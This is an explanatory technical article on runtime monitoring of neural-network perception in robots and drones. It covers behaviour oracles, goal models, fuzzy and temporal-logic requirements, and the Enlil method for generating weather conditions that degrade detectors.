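# Runtime monitoring and control of learned components in safety-critical robots and drones

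## Why learned components need checking while the robot runs

Runtime monitoring is a safety measure for robots, drones and vehicles that rely on machine learning. While the machine operates, additional software checks whether a neural network is still fit for the current conditions. If it is not, the software makes the machine slow down, switch to a different component or stop. For example, a small rover that carries tools around a construction site might detect people and vehicles with a camera and a neural network trained mostly on pictures taken in clear weather. When a dump truck leaves a cloud of dust between the rover and a worker, the network still produces output at the same rate and in the same format. If it misses the worker, its list of detections looks exactly as it would with nobody there, and the rover drives on at its usual speed.

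Engineers call the network a learning-enabled component because it acquired its behaviour from data. The rover is a learning-enabled system because it contains at least one such component. *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Langford's 2022 dissertation at Michigan State University, uses the terms this way. *Assured Autonomy*, a programme page from DARPA, the US military's research agency, also includes components that keep learning in the field. The rover's detector stopped learning when its training ended, but it is still at risk of failing because the site around it keeps changing.

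Dust is a known unknown, meaning that engineers can describe and simulate it but cannot say in advance how a particular cloud will affect the detector. Langford took an image classifier that was right on 91% of its test pictures and drew a single artificial raindrop on some of them. Some drops left the answer unchanged and others made it wrong, and he could not tell which would happen without running the classifier. Conditions that nobody has thought to describe are harder to handle, and most of the methods below are not presented as a way to do so.

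Possible remedies can improve robustness or resilience. Robustness is a component's ability to keep performing acceptably when conditions change. For example, a robust detector would still find the worker through thin dust. Resilience is a system's ability to adapt so that a failing component does not cause a system failure. If the detector could not find the worker through the dust, a resilient rover would slow down or stop.

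### Scoring a detector

An object detector outputs a labelled rectangle for each object it detects in an image. It can mark an object that isn't there or miss one that is, and engineers score these errors separately. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it found. The F-score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

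Suppose a set of test pictures contains ten people, and engineers score the same detector on it in clear air and again in dust:

| Condition | Correct detections | False detections | People missed | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8/9 = 89% | 8/10 = 80% | 84% |
| Dust | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4/4 = 100% | 4/10 = 40% | 57% |

In dust, the detector's precision rose even though it missed six out of ten people. Recall is usually the main concern for a machine that must not hit people, and a report that gives only precision could completely hide these misses.

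Calculating recall requires a count of the people who are actually in the pictures. In a laboratory, a person counts them by hand, but nobody does this on the construction site while the rover is running. Software can therefore only estimate recall during operation, and much of the field follows from this limitation. One way to make the estimate is with a behaviour oracle, a separate model that predicts from the current picture how well the detector will perform.

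### What testing before deployment leaves open

Langford's own rover had a good detector by these measures. He collected 2,500 labelled pictures of people and deer in a controlled test environment, trained the network on 2,000 of them and tested it on the other 500. Its precision was 98.8% and its recall 94.8%, for an F-score of 96.8%, but it still missed about one object in twenty. A larger problem is that the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the score is little evidence of how well the detector would work in other environments.

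Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, argue that accuracy on a test set can give too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble the data already collected. They expect machines in the field to have to act in states they never encountered in training. Langford notes that training and test pictures often share superficial regularities, such as a typical background, and that a network can learn to rely on these instead of on the object itself. It will then do well on both sets but fail on a third that lacks those regularities, and no amount of testing on the second set will expose the weakness.

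Testing under more conditions helps, and engineers should do it, but the number of cases grows very quickly. Langford describes simulated rain by its angle, density, intensity and a random seed. Ten settings for each of the first three give 1,000 kinds of rain. Combining these with ten densities and ten intensities of dust gives 100,000 kinds of weather. One of the driving datasets he used has 1,108 validation pictures, so testing every picture in every kind of weather would take about 111 million detections. That total excludes glare, darkness and scratches on the lens. Nobody would test this way, and a well-chosen sample can do far better than a full grid, but it leaves gaps in places the engineers do not know about. Formal methods, which try to prove that a system cannot enter a dangerous state, face the same growth in the number of states, and Ellis and colleagues describe them as challenging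 to scale for that reason.

Learned components are also hard to certify. Collins Aerospace, which led one of the teams in DARPA's programme, describes civil aviation certification as resting on the idea that engineers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. This is demanding but possible for an engine controller, but it is hard to see what a complete specification would look like for a network that finds people in pictures. Engineers train such networks because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a person.

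Retraining the detector on dusty pictures works only if the camera still records some trace of the worker. If the dust hides the worker completely, the picture is the same as one of the same cloud with nobody behind it, and a detector that has only the picture to go on must give the same answer for both scenes. It either misses the person in one scene or reports a person who isn't there in the other. More training can only change which of these errors it makes. The rover can still slow down, keep a wider distance, wait, or use a sensor that does not depend on light.

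All of this requires the machine to detect that its view is bad, which is not easy on public roads either. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car killed a pedestrian. One aim was to assess whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. In March 2026 the agency moved the case, which by then covered 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage required before it can seek a recall. According to the Reuters report *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (Malay Mail, 2026), Tesla added a system to detect degraded camera vision when it began dropping radar in mid-2021. The regulator is concerned that this system failed to detect common conditions such as glare and dust,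 or gave no alert until immediately before a crash.

These were a regulator's concerns in an open investigation, not findings, and the agency said only that the nine crashes may be tied to the problem. The case is still a useful warning because the cars had a monitor. A monitor can miss a condition just as a detector can miss a person, and when an alarm comes a moment before the collision, the driver can do almost nothing. The agency reported that, according to Tesla's own analysis, an updated version of the monitor might have affected three of the incidents.

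### Three aims behind the word "trustworthy"

Much of this work is called "trustworthy" or "trusted" AI, a loose term that can cause confusion. Langford lists guidelines that break it down into reliability, fairness, robustness, interpretability and the measurement of uncertainty. For a robot in bad visibility, it helps to separate three narrower aims: detecting the bad visibility, performing better in it, and keeping the robot safe despite it.

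A system can achieve any one of these without the others. Software that correctly detects dust but doesn't pass on the warning protects no one. A detector retrained on dusty pictures may find more people in thin dust but give no sign when the dust becomes too thick for it. A backup controller that brakes whenever the vehicle gets too close to an obstacle can prevent a collision without any information about why the main software failed, as long as it measures the distance correctly itself.

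The aims also call for different evidence. Engineers count missed and false alarms to show that a monitor detects dust, and compare recall before and after retraining to show that a detector has improved. Neither measurement is enough to show that the vehicle is safe, because safety also depends on its speed, its braking distance and how early the warning comes. In one live test described in DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), software detected that something was obscuring the camera feed of a small taxiing aircraft and stopped the aircraft until it could safely resume. This response combined detection and safety but did not improve the aircraft's vision. Stopping also interrupts work, and a construction company will soon switch off a rover that halts at every puff of dust, even if it hits nobody.

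### ROS, and the frameworks built on it

The Michigan State rovers run on ROS, the Robot Operating System. Despite its name, ROS is middleware, software that a robot's separate programs use to exchange messages. ROS calls each program a node and each named channel a topic. A node publishes messages on a topic, and every node subscribed to that topic receives them. On the rover, a camera node publishes pictures, the detector receives them and publishes a list of objects, and a planning node uses that list to work out a path. A node that needs an answer can also send another node a direct request, which ROS calls a service. The nodes can run on several processors, on or off the robot.

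This arrangement suits monitoring well because a new program can subscribe to the camera topic and receive the same pictures as the detector, without any change to the detector. However, ROS delivers messages but provides no assurance about what the robot does with them.

In October 2020, Cheng, Clark and colleagues addressed that gap in *AC-ROS*. They asked how to make sure that a self-adaptive robot, one that changes its own settings during operation, still meets its requirements after each change. They started from an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated safety claim. Assurance cases are usually written as documents, but in *AC-ROS* the assurance case is a model that the robot's software consults while running. The model drives a MAPE-K loop, a control loop that monitors, analyses, plans and executes changes using shared knowledge.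 The group tested the framework on EvoRally, a one-fifth-scale vehicle. It did not deal with the particular uncertainty of learned components.

A year later, *MoDALAS*, by Langford, Chan and colleagues, included learned components. The framework evaluates a goal model, which breaks a system's objectives into a hierarchy of checkable requirements. It uses behaviour oracles to assess whether a learned component can meet its requirements under the current conditions. If it can't, the system adapts. An extended version followed in 2023, and one of its demonstrations was a rover that slows down in a dust cloud. Of the three aims, MoDALAS addresses detection and safety, but it does not change the detector.

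In 2022 the group reorganised the approach as a set of composable services, first in a paper and then at greater length in Langford's dissertation. Each service is a small program with one job, so engineers can, for example, update a model for rain without retraining and revalidating the one for clear weather. The dissertation also adds the missing aim of performing better in the bad condition, by preparing alternative versions of the detector that the system can swap in during operation. Langford demonstrated this design on a rover. The journal version, *Anunnaki* (Langford, Zilberman and Cheng, 2024), applies the framework to an unmanned aerial vehicle as well.

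DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme addresses many of the same problems on a larger scale. It was starting in August 2017, when Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) reported on a meeting for prospective research teams. The programme is built around "continual assurance", in which engineers establish provisionally, at design time, that a system is safe and works correctly, then monitor, update and re-evaluate that judgement during operation as the system and its surroundings change. Older assurance practice relied on development standards and tests, and assumed that a system would not keep learning after deployment.

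After 18 months of research, the DARPA teams had tried their tools on an aircraft, a military ground vehicle and an underwater vehicle. The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, called the progress significant but said that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. His goals for the second phase included better coverage of hazards and robustness to changes in the environment. Ellis and colleagues later credited the programme with advances in formal methods and runtime monitoring, but said the remaining gaps will stay unclear until researchers work out how such methods fit into the ordinary process of specifying, building, testing and maintaining a machine.

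## Writing requirements that can be evaluated during operation

Requirements must be specified precisely before they can be monitored. Software cannot check that "the rover must drive safely near people" until someone decides how close is near, how fast is safe and which of the rover's measurements to use. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, warn that people can easily misinterpret requirements in ordinary language, and describe formal languages with well-defined meanings as more reliable. A rover that checks itself also needs formal languages because its software can only evaluate formulas over values that it has.

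MoDALAS turns the claim into a formula in two stages. Engineers first set out the argument that the rover is safe, then break its objectives down into requirements and attach a small test to each one.

### From a safety claim to a goal model

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) presents an assurance case as a diagram. The top box holds a claim, called a "goal", and the boxes under it split the claim into narrower ones. Each branch ends in a "solution", a piece of evidence such as a test report. Other boxes record strategies, assumptions, justifications and context.

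In one of Langford's examples, the top claim is that a rover can patrol its environment successfully. The claims under it are that the rover visits each waypoint within an allotted time, avoids collisions and keeps its battery at a safe level. The diagram also records the assumption that the rover can reach every waypoint. If a parked digger blocks the route, a reader can see from the diagram that the claim about visiting waypoints may not hold.

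The top claim in the argument for MoDALAS is that the rover navigates its environment safely. Software tests, formal analysis and other work done before deployment provide part of the support. The rest comes from a claim that the rover still meets its requirements as conditions change, which is supported by evaluating the goal model while the rover drives. Unlike a test report, the result of this evaluation can change during operation and stop supporting the claim. Whether such an argument is strong enough to justify deployment is a separate question.

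The goal model uses a second notation, KAOS, in which a goal is something the system must achieve. Engineers split each goal into sub-goals until they reach requirements that a measurement can confirm, then assign each requirement to an agent, the component responsible for it. An obstacle is an event that threatens a goal, and a resolution is an alternative goal that applies when the obstacle occurs.

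In Langford's rover model, the object detector may be degraded, meaning that it performs worse than it should, or compromised, meaning that its performance is unacceptable. A behaviour oracle predicts which of these applies from the current camera image. If the detector is degraded, the rover must stay at least 1.0 m away from objects and drive no faster than 0.2 m/s. If it is compromised, the rover must stop.

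This partly avoids the certification problem described earlier, because engineers can specify what the rover must do when the network is unreliable even if they cannot fully specify the network.

### Evaluating the rover's formula

Each requirement in the goal model has a utility function, which turns measured system values into a score from 0 to 1. The simplest kind gives 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Langford's software reads the diagram from a file, works down from the top goal and joins the conditions into one logical expression. The path planner and GPS must be working, the rover must have a three-dimensional map of nearby points, and either the lidar (a laser distance sensor) or the camera must be on. The expression then limits distance and speed:

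| Situation | Minimum distance to objects | Maximum speed | Time to cover that distance at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian detected | 0.8 m | 0.3 m/s | 2.7 s |
| Pedestrian detected | 0.5 m | 0.4 m/s | 1.3 s |
| Detector degraded | 1.0 m | 0.2 m/s | 5 s |
| Detector compromised | no additional limit | 0 m/s | – |

The last column is calculated by simple division and assumes the object stays still. It roughly shows how much time the cautious mode adds.

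Suppose the rover is driving at 0.3 m/s, 0.9 m from a parked truck, with no pedestrian in view. All the conditions hold. Dust then blows across the camera, and the oracle reports that the detector is degraded. Both the distance and the speed now break the stricter limits, so the expression becomes false and the rover looks for a suitable response. If the rover had been 3.0 m away and moving at 0.1 m/s, the expression would have stayed true despite the dust, and the rover would not have needed to change anything yet.

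This expression is short enough to review by hand, and a review finds two problems. The printed limits are looser when a pedestrian is present than when nobody is, apparently because two pairs of numbers were swapped. This order happens to help when the detector misses a worker whom the lidar still registers as an object, because the rover then applies the stricter pair. The distance condition also applies at every speed, so if a worker walks up to a stationary rover and stands 0.3 m away, the expression becomes false even though the rover is behaving correctly.

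Engineers also have to connect each name in the goal model to a measurement by hand. For example, they must specify which ROS topic carries a distance or a tyre pressure. This keeps the model reusable on another robot, but logical checks of the model will not detect a wrong connection or unit.

### Allowing for small deviations

Strict requirements are a problem with real sensors because noise alone can cause a violation. For example, a reading of 1.9 newtons violates a requirement for a friction reading of exactly 2 newtons. Whittle and colleagues proposed RELAX, a requirements language that lets engineers mark where some deviation is acceptable. "The system SHALL detect obstacles within 10 metres" is strict. If engineers replace this with "AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE to 10 metres", a system that detects an obstacle only at 8 metres partly satisfies the requirement. Engineers also record which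 property of the environment is uncertain, what the system can monitor, and how the two are related.

RELAX bases its partial credit on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A goal that needs all of its sub-goals (AND) gets the lowest of their scores, and a goal that needs only one of them (OR) gets the highest. A threshold then converts the score into a pass or a fail.

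Langford demonstrates this with the goal of giving the rover enough braking power, which depends on both friction and tyre pressure. The friction score falls linearly from 1 at the target of 2 newtons to 0 at 1.5, so a reading of 1.9 scores (1.9 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. The pressure score falls as the pressure moves above or below its target. With a target of 32 psi and a tolerance of 2, a reading of 31.9 scores 1 − 0.1 / 2 = 0.95.

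| Measurement | Reading | Target and tolerance | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 1.9 N | 2 N, down to 1.5 N | 0 | 0.8 |
| Tyre pressure | 31.9 psi | 32 psi, ± 2 psi | 0 | 0.95 |
| Braking goal (minimum) | | threshold 0.5 | 0, fail | 0.8, pass |

The rover would treat these readings as a possible brake failure under the strict version, and might call a human supervisor, but it would carry on under the relaxed version.

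Langford states the tyre pressure target as 221 ± 14 kPa, which is about 32 ± 2 psi, but gives the rover's reading as 31.9 with no unit. The reported score of 0.95 is correct only if both values are in psi. Software that compared 31.9 with 221 would score the tyre at 0, and the braking goal would fail.

The printed code for the scores has other errors. It subtracts in the wrong order, which would make the pressure score −0.95. The friction function compares the reading with the tolerance instead of the target, so it gives a full score to any friction of 0.5 newtons or more. These are probably slips in the write-up, because the reported scores match the correct formulas. In a working monitor, such errors could make it always pass bad brakes. Engineers can catch them easily by testing each utility function at its target, at both edges of its tolerance and well outside that range.

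A 0.5 threshold makes the fuzzy scores here equivalent to two ordinary pass/fail conditions with sensible tolerances. The minimum of the two scores is above 0.5 exactly when both scores are, which happens when friction is above 1.75 newtons and the pressure is within 1 psi of its target. Any combination of AND and OR with a single threshold on the final score can likewise be replaced by ordinary conditions. The strict version does badly in the comparison mainly because it has no tolerance. The scores are more useful before the threshold is applied, since a braking score that drifts from 0.95 to 0.6 over a week is a reason to inspect the rover even though it still passes.

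### Choosing limits and finding omissions

The scores depend heavily on the tolerances. If an engineer widened the friction tolerance from 0.5 to 1 newton, the reading of 1.9 would score 0.9 instead of 0.8, with no change to the brakes. In Langford's method, a domain expert sets the thresholds, and the method provides no way to check whether they are appropriate. A limit of 0.2 m/s at 1.0 m therefore needs separate evidence, such as braking tests on loose gravel with a loaded rover.

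Thresholds for the detector raise a similar problem. In the rover example, a drop in recall of less than 5% compared with clear conditions counts as "little impact", and a drop of 10% or more means the detector is compromised. These categories measure only the change in recall. If a detector finds 80% of people in clear air and 77% in light dust, the dust counts as having little impact, but the detector misses almost one person in four. A requirement for the rover should therefore also set a minimum recall.

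In RELAX, engineers decide which requirements may be relaxed. They keep the strict word "SHALL" for invariants, the requirements that must always hold, and allow flexibility only in the others, so that a robot can temporarily give up something less important to protect something critical. For the construction rover, stopping when the detector is compromised is an invariant, but the schedule for photographing the site can be relaxed because a late photograph harms no one.

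Relaxing the braking requirement, which is Langford's example, is harder to justify. He suggests relaxing it when, for instance, visibility is poor and the rover is travelling below 10 m/s. But the rover's model limits its speed to 0.4 m/s, so the speed condition is always met, and good brakes matter most when visibility is poor. The relaxation is defensible if the rover can still stop in time with the weakest brakes that pass, at 1.75 newtons of friction. If it can't, the tolerance goes beyond allowing for sensor noise and lets the rover drive with brakes that are too weak.

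Omitted hazards are more serious than badly chosen limits because they produce no warning. If the goal model covers only objects that stand above the ground and the rover approaches an open trench, every condition holds and the expression stays true right up to the edge. Langford's printed expression omits the braking terms, although the diagram and the worked evaluation both include them, so a rover running exactly that expression would not react to a flat tyre.

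KAOS gives engineers a way to look for such gaps, since they can take each goal in turn and ask what might defeat it. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a thesis written at the German Aerospace Center, offers a second way. He sorts the things worth monitoring on an unmanned aircraft into five levels:

| Level | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Item (a single part) | The lidar produces at least one valid measurement every second |
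| System | The perception software receives lidar and camera data no more than 100 ms apart |
| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second |
| Mission | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G |
| Operation | If an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft begins a safe landing within 30 seconds |

Going through these levels for the construction rover quickly turns up possible missing conditions. The rover's expression checks that the lidar is on, for example, but not how old the last measurement is. If the data stopped arriving and the stored distance stayed at 3.0 m, the distance condition would still hold. Langford's monitoring software watches for some faults of this kind, such as a slow camera frame rate. Neither method can show that a list of hazards is complete.

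### Requirements about time

Almost all of Schirmer's examples involve time or order, while the rover's expression describes a single instant. If a lens flare blinds the camera while the rover is moving, the requirement for zero speed fails immediately, because no vehicle can stop instantly. This failure works as a trigger, but the expression cannot be used to distinguish a rover that stops within a second from one that takes ten.

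Temporal logics add operators for this purpose. RELAX has some of its own, such as EVENTUALLY and UNTIL, although the braking example doesn't need them. A common choice for robots is Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which works directly on measured values such as speed. In STL, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", and either one can carry a time interval. If c is the detector's category, with 2 meaning compromised, and v is the rover's speed in metres per second, the stopping requirement could be:

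□( c = 2 → ◇[0,1] □[0,5] v ≤ 0.01 )

Whenever the detector is compromised, the rover must stop within one second and remain stopped for at least five seconds. The limit of 0.01 allows for noise in the speed sensor. The inner "always" prevents the rover from complying by stopping for an instant once a second and creeping forward in between.

STL can also measure by how much a requirement is met or missed. In Schirmer's rules, AND and "always" take a minimum, while OR and "eventually" take a maximum, much as in RELAX. The result is a margin called robustness, and its sign shows whether the requirement held. (This is unrelated to a detector's robustness to dust.) Suppose the rover is still rolling at 0.08 m/s at its one-second deadline and stops soon afterwards. Its margin is 0.01 − 0.08 = −0.07, so it was 0.07 m/s too fast at the deadline. An engineer who combines speeds and distances in one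 formula should first put them on a common scale, or the minimum will compare metres with metres per second.

Timing requirements also affect when a monitor can reach a verdict. It can report a missed stop after one second, but it needs at least five seconds to confirm a successful one. Some requirements never get a verdict, such as Schirmer's example of a condition that must recur forever, which no finite recording can prove or disprove.

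A requirement can also reduce false alarms by tolerating deviations that last less than a set time, as well as small ones. Schirmer cites aviation guidance that monitors should tolerate short-lived nuisances, such as a momentary jump in GPS position, when they do not compromise safety. For dust, an engineer might require several bad frames in a row before the rover slows down, which would delay its response to real dust by that many frames.

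Writing such checks by hand is error-prone. Schirmer compares two monitors for a requirement that an aircraft's altitude must rise over three consecutive readings within a second of a command to climb. The handwritten monitor takes about 40 lines and a separate timing thread, while the one in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data, takes three lines. RTLola's tools can also work out in advance how much memory the monitor will need, which matters on a small onboard computer. Schirmer concedes that no single specification language covers every kind of requirement, that most of the tools are academic, and that few engineers learn them in their training.

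### Missions with several stages

Long missions are awkward to express in a single formula. Many robots already run on behaviour trees, which arrange actions into sequences, alternatives and repetitions. Schirmer's temporal behaviour trees use the same structure for monitoring, and their leaves are formulas in a language such as STL. In his main example, a drone landing on a moving ship has to reach a position behind the ship, hold it for a while, move above the landing point and descend.

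To check a recorded flight against a sequence, the software looks for the cuts that make each piece of the recording best fit its stage. This can show an engineer that the drone reached the right position but didn't hold it, whereas a single formula for the whole landing might show only a failure. The time an exact search takes can grow with the cube of the recording's length, so Schirmer uses approximations for long flights. *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (2025) addresses how to change a failed recording as little as possible so that it meets the specification.

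Other researchers use these specifications to produce behaviour as well as to check it. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns them into rewards for training. In *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Dong, Huang and Han (2026) generate ordinary behaviour trees directly from STL requirements and prove that the trees satisfy them. They tried the method on a physical quadrotor with six specifications. The proof relies on a model of the workspace, so it does not cover hazards missing from both the model and the requirements.

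Monitoring a temporal behaviour tree during the flight is harder than checking a recording afterwards. For example, a drone may have to reach its position and then stay within a speed limit until it lands. Once it reaches the position, the monitor could move on to the second stage. If the drone then briefly exceeds the limit, the flight may still comply, because the first stage could have ended a little later. In the worst case, the monitor has to keep track of every possible cut between the stages. Schirmer left the general problem open but suggests two shortcuts. The monitor can move on as soon as a stage is complete, at the risk of some false alarms, or the robot's controller can report which stage is active. The second is a natural choice for a robot that already runs on a behaviour tree, since its controller already tracks the active stage. Research on the general problem continues,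 and *Ternary Logic Encodings of Temporal Behavior Trees with Application to Control Synthesis* (2026) cites a 2025 conference paper on monitoring such trees online.

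## Finding failure conditions and training a monitor to predict them

The rover's rules for slowing down and stopping depend on the behaviour oracle's category. Training an oracle takes thousands of pictures, each labelled with how well the detector works in the conditions shown, and nobody has a set of real dust cloud pictures labelled this way. *Know What You Know* (Langford and Cheng, 2021) presented a method called Enlil that produces the examples by simulation.

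For the construction rover, engineers would choose dust as the known unknown and write software that draws dust clouds of any thickness onto ordinary pictures. Enlil generates many different clouds, runs the detector on pictures with each cloud added, and sorts the clouds into categories by how much they reduce the detector's recall. It then trains a second neural network, the oracle, to predict the category from a picture alone. The oracle is the only part of Enlil that runs on the rover.

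### Describing a condition and grading its effect

Engineers begin by listing the settings that define one version of a condition. Langford calls each version an operating context. Fog has two settings, density and intensity. A raindrop on the lens has four: its horizontal and vertical position, its radius and its blur. A lens flare has seven. The software applies each context to images in which people have already labeled the objects. Adding fog doesn't move the objects, so the labels stay correct.

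The detector processes the same images with and without the fog, and the difference in recall is the fog's effect. In MoDALAS, a recall loss below 5% counts as little impact, a loss of 10% or more as compromised, and anything in between as degraded.

These percentages could be percentage points or relative losses. Langford calls the quantity the "change in recall", which suggests a plain subtraction, but he gives no formula. Suppose a detector finds 80% of people in clear air and 71% in dust:

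| Reading | Calculation | Loss | Category | Rover's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 80 − 71 | 9 | Degraded | Slow to 0.2 m/s |
| Relative loss | (80 − 71) / 80 | 11.25% | Compromised | Stop |

The relative loss is always larger than the absolute loss unless the detector started out perfect, so it is the more cautious reading. The choice hardly matters for Langford's rover detector, which had a recall of 94.8%. It would count as compromised at 84.8% using the absolute loss and at about 85.3% using the relative loss. For a detector that starts at 70%, the limits are 60% and 63%. Engineers should put the formula in the requirement, because otherwise two programmers could easily implement it differently.

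### Searching for varied conditions

The simplest way to collect contexts is to choose their settings at random, but the resulting collection is often very unbalanced. In one of Langford's experiments, random sampling produced 50 harmless lens flares for every one that substantially reduced overall recall. A network trained on that collection can be right most of the time by classifying every flare as harmless.

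Searching only for the worst case doesn't help either. The worst fog is usually the thickest the simulator can produce, which engineers can find without a search. A search that rewards only damage would also tend to return many near-copies of the same fog. An oracle trained on them would have little basis for distinguishing fog that calls for slower driving from fog that calls for a stop.

Enlil uses novelty search instead. This is an evolutionary method that favours candidates for being different from those it has already found. Enlil runs a separate search for each behaviour category, so the results cover the whole range of effects on the detector, from harmless to severe. Within a category, it looks for contexts that differ as much as possible. (Enki, a related tool that Langford uses for retraining, rewards differences in the detector's behaviour directly.)

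In simplified form, the search for one category works like this:

```
find_contexts(target_category, generations):
    archive = empty
    population = random contexts
    repeat for the given number of generations:
        select contexts from the population
        combine their settings and change some at random
        for each context in the population:
            apply it to the test pictures
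            run the detector and measure its behaviour
        remove contexts outside target_category
        compute the novelty of each remaining context
        remove contexts whose novelty is below a threshold
        add the rest to the archive
        trim the archive to its maximum size
    return archive
```

A context's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive:

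novelty(p) = (1/k) × the sum of ‖p − pᵢ‖ over the k nearest archived contexts pᵢ

Here p lists the context's settings and the detector's measured behaviour as numbers. A simplified example uses only the density and intensity of fog, with k = 2. The archive holds three fogs, at (0.5, 0.6), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.5). A new fog at (0.5, 0.5) lies 0.1 and 0.3 from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.2. Another at (0.1, 0.9) lies 0.50 and 0.81 away, so its novelty is about 0.65. If both belong to the target category, the search ranks the second higher.

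The settings need a common scale before anyone computes these distances. The random seed for simulated rainfall runs from 0 to 100 while the rainfall density runs from 0 to 1, so without scaling, the seed would account for almost all of the distance. Even after scaling, the gap between two seeds is a poor measure of how much the rain differs, because rain generated with seed 10 is no more like rain generated with seed 11 than rain generated with seed 90.

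The printed algorithm also does not specify how to refill the population after removing every context outside the target category. If the category is rare, this step could remove the entire first generation, so anyone who implements the algorithm has to choose a refill method.

### Training the oracle

Each training example consists of an altered picture, the settings that produced the alteration, and the category measured for those settings. The oracle has four parts. The first separates the interference, such as fog, from the rest of the picture, and the second reduces the interference to features. The third estimates the settings from these features, for example a fog density of 0.6. The fourth predicts the category from the estimated settings.

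Langford trains the last part first, then freezes it while the whole network learns to estimate the settings. This is meant to make the features describe the weather, rather than anything that happens to help with the final answer. The oracle therefore also outputs a description that a person can check. If that description includes heavy rain on a dry day, something is wrong with the oracle.

The category depends on the picture only through the estimated settings, which describe the interference and not the people. The drawback is that an oracle working as designed would give the same answer for a given dust cloud whether the worker stands in front of it or behind it.

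### Results on KITTI and Waymo pictures

Langford tested Enlil on KITTI and the Waymo Open Dataset, two public collections of driving images that mostly show clear weather. For both he used RetinaNet, a 2017 detector, so the results are weak evidence of how current detectors perform in fog. On unaltered images, the KITTI detector had a recall of 88% overall but only 70% for pedestrians and cyclists. The Waymo detector had a recall of 95% overall and 91% for pedestrians and cyclists, although another chapter of the dissertation gives a recall of 74% for a Waymo detector with the same architecture.

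He simulated fog, lens flare, single raindrops on the lens, and rainfall, and sorted the resulting contexts into three categories that differ from those in MoDALAS. A context counted as "objects missed" if overall recall dropped by more than 5%. It counted as "pedestrians missed" if overall recall did not drop that much but recall for pedestrians dropped by more than 1%. All other contexts counted as harmless.

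Langford built collections of 300, 600 and 1,200 contexts. The table shows how many candidates each method needed for a balanced collection of 1,200. The numbers for random sampling are projections from the proportions he observed.

| Pictures and condition | Random ratio (objects missed : pedestrians missed : harmless) | Candidates, random | Candidates, Enlil |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 19:1:6 | 15,285 | 1,691 |
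| KITTI, lens flare | 1:1:13 | 6,286 | 1,431 |
| KITTI, raindrop | 1:1:4 | 2,712 | 1,428 |
| KITTI, rainfall | 19:1:1 | 8,581 | 1,581 |
| Waymo, fog | 6:2:1 | 3,650 | 1,437 |
| Waymo, lens flare | 1:8:50 | 24,233 | 1,409 |
| Waymo, raindrop | 1:3:16 | 8,103 | 1,421 |
| Waymo, rainfall | 9:1:1 | 4,362 | 1,473 |

Random sampling would need about 2 to 17 times as many candidates as Enlil to build a balanced collection. (The projection for KITTI fog looks too high, since a ratio of 19:1:6 implies about 10,400.) Testing each candidate requires running the detector on a set of images, so Enlil saves a lot of computation when one category is rare. Random sampling is quicker if engineers can accept an unbalanced collection. Enlil took about an hour longer per trial on a single workstation, which Langford considers tolerable for work done before deployment.

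He then trained an oracle on each collection and tested it on separate pictures with random weather added. These are the results for collections of 1,200, as the percentage of correct predictions in each category:

| Pictures and condition | Objects missed | Pedestrians missed | Harmless | Mean, Enlil | Mean, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 98.5 | 90.1 | 76.4 | 88.3 | 63.4 |
| KITTI, lens flare | 85.0 | 75.3 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 70.0 |
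| KITTI, raindrop | 89.3 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 |
| KITTI, rainfall | 89.7 | 73.3 | 27.3 | 63.4 | 57.6 |
| Waymo, fog | 97.8 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
| Waymo, lens flare | 80.4 | 40.3 | 80.3 | 67.0 | 51.4 |
| Waymo, raindrop | 77.0 | 52.8 | 88.4 | 72.8 | 63.3 |
| Waymo, rainfall | 82.1 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 59.6 | 49.4 |

Guessing would give a mean of about 33%. Across all three collection sizes, the Enlil oracles had a higher mean than the randomly trained oracles in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. The clearest case is fog on KITTI, where the randomly trained oracles identified no examples of the pedestrian category at any size.

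The comparison would be more convincing against a stronger baseline. The published training procedure weights every context in a collection equally. Engineers commonly handle uneven data by weighting rare examples more heavily or repeating them, which takes almost no extra effort. Enlil's advantage might shrink if the random collection were treated that way.

The means also hide errors that would matter on a rover. In harmless rainfall on KITTI, the oracle was right only 27.3% of the time, so it would have raised a false alarm in nearly three cases out of four. Expanding the collection from 300 to 1,200 raised the mean for rainfall only from 63.1% to 63.4%, which suggests that more examples of the same kind would not fix the problem.

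For lens flare on Waymo, the oracle recognised only 40.3% of the flares that endangered pedestrians. It may have classified some of the others as "objects missed", which would still make a cautious rover slow down, but the rover would not slow down for any classified as harmless. The published tables do not separate these two errors, so readers cannot use them to calculate how often the oracle would have let a rover drive on when it should have slowed.

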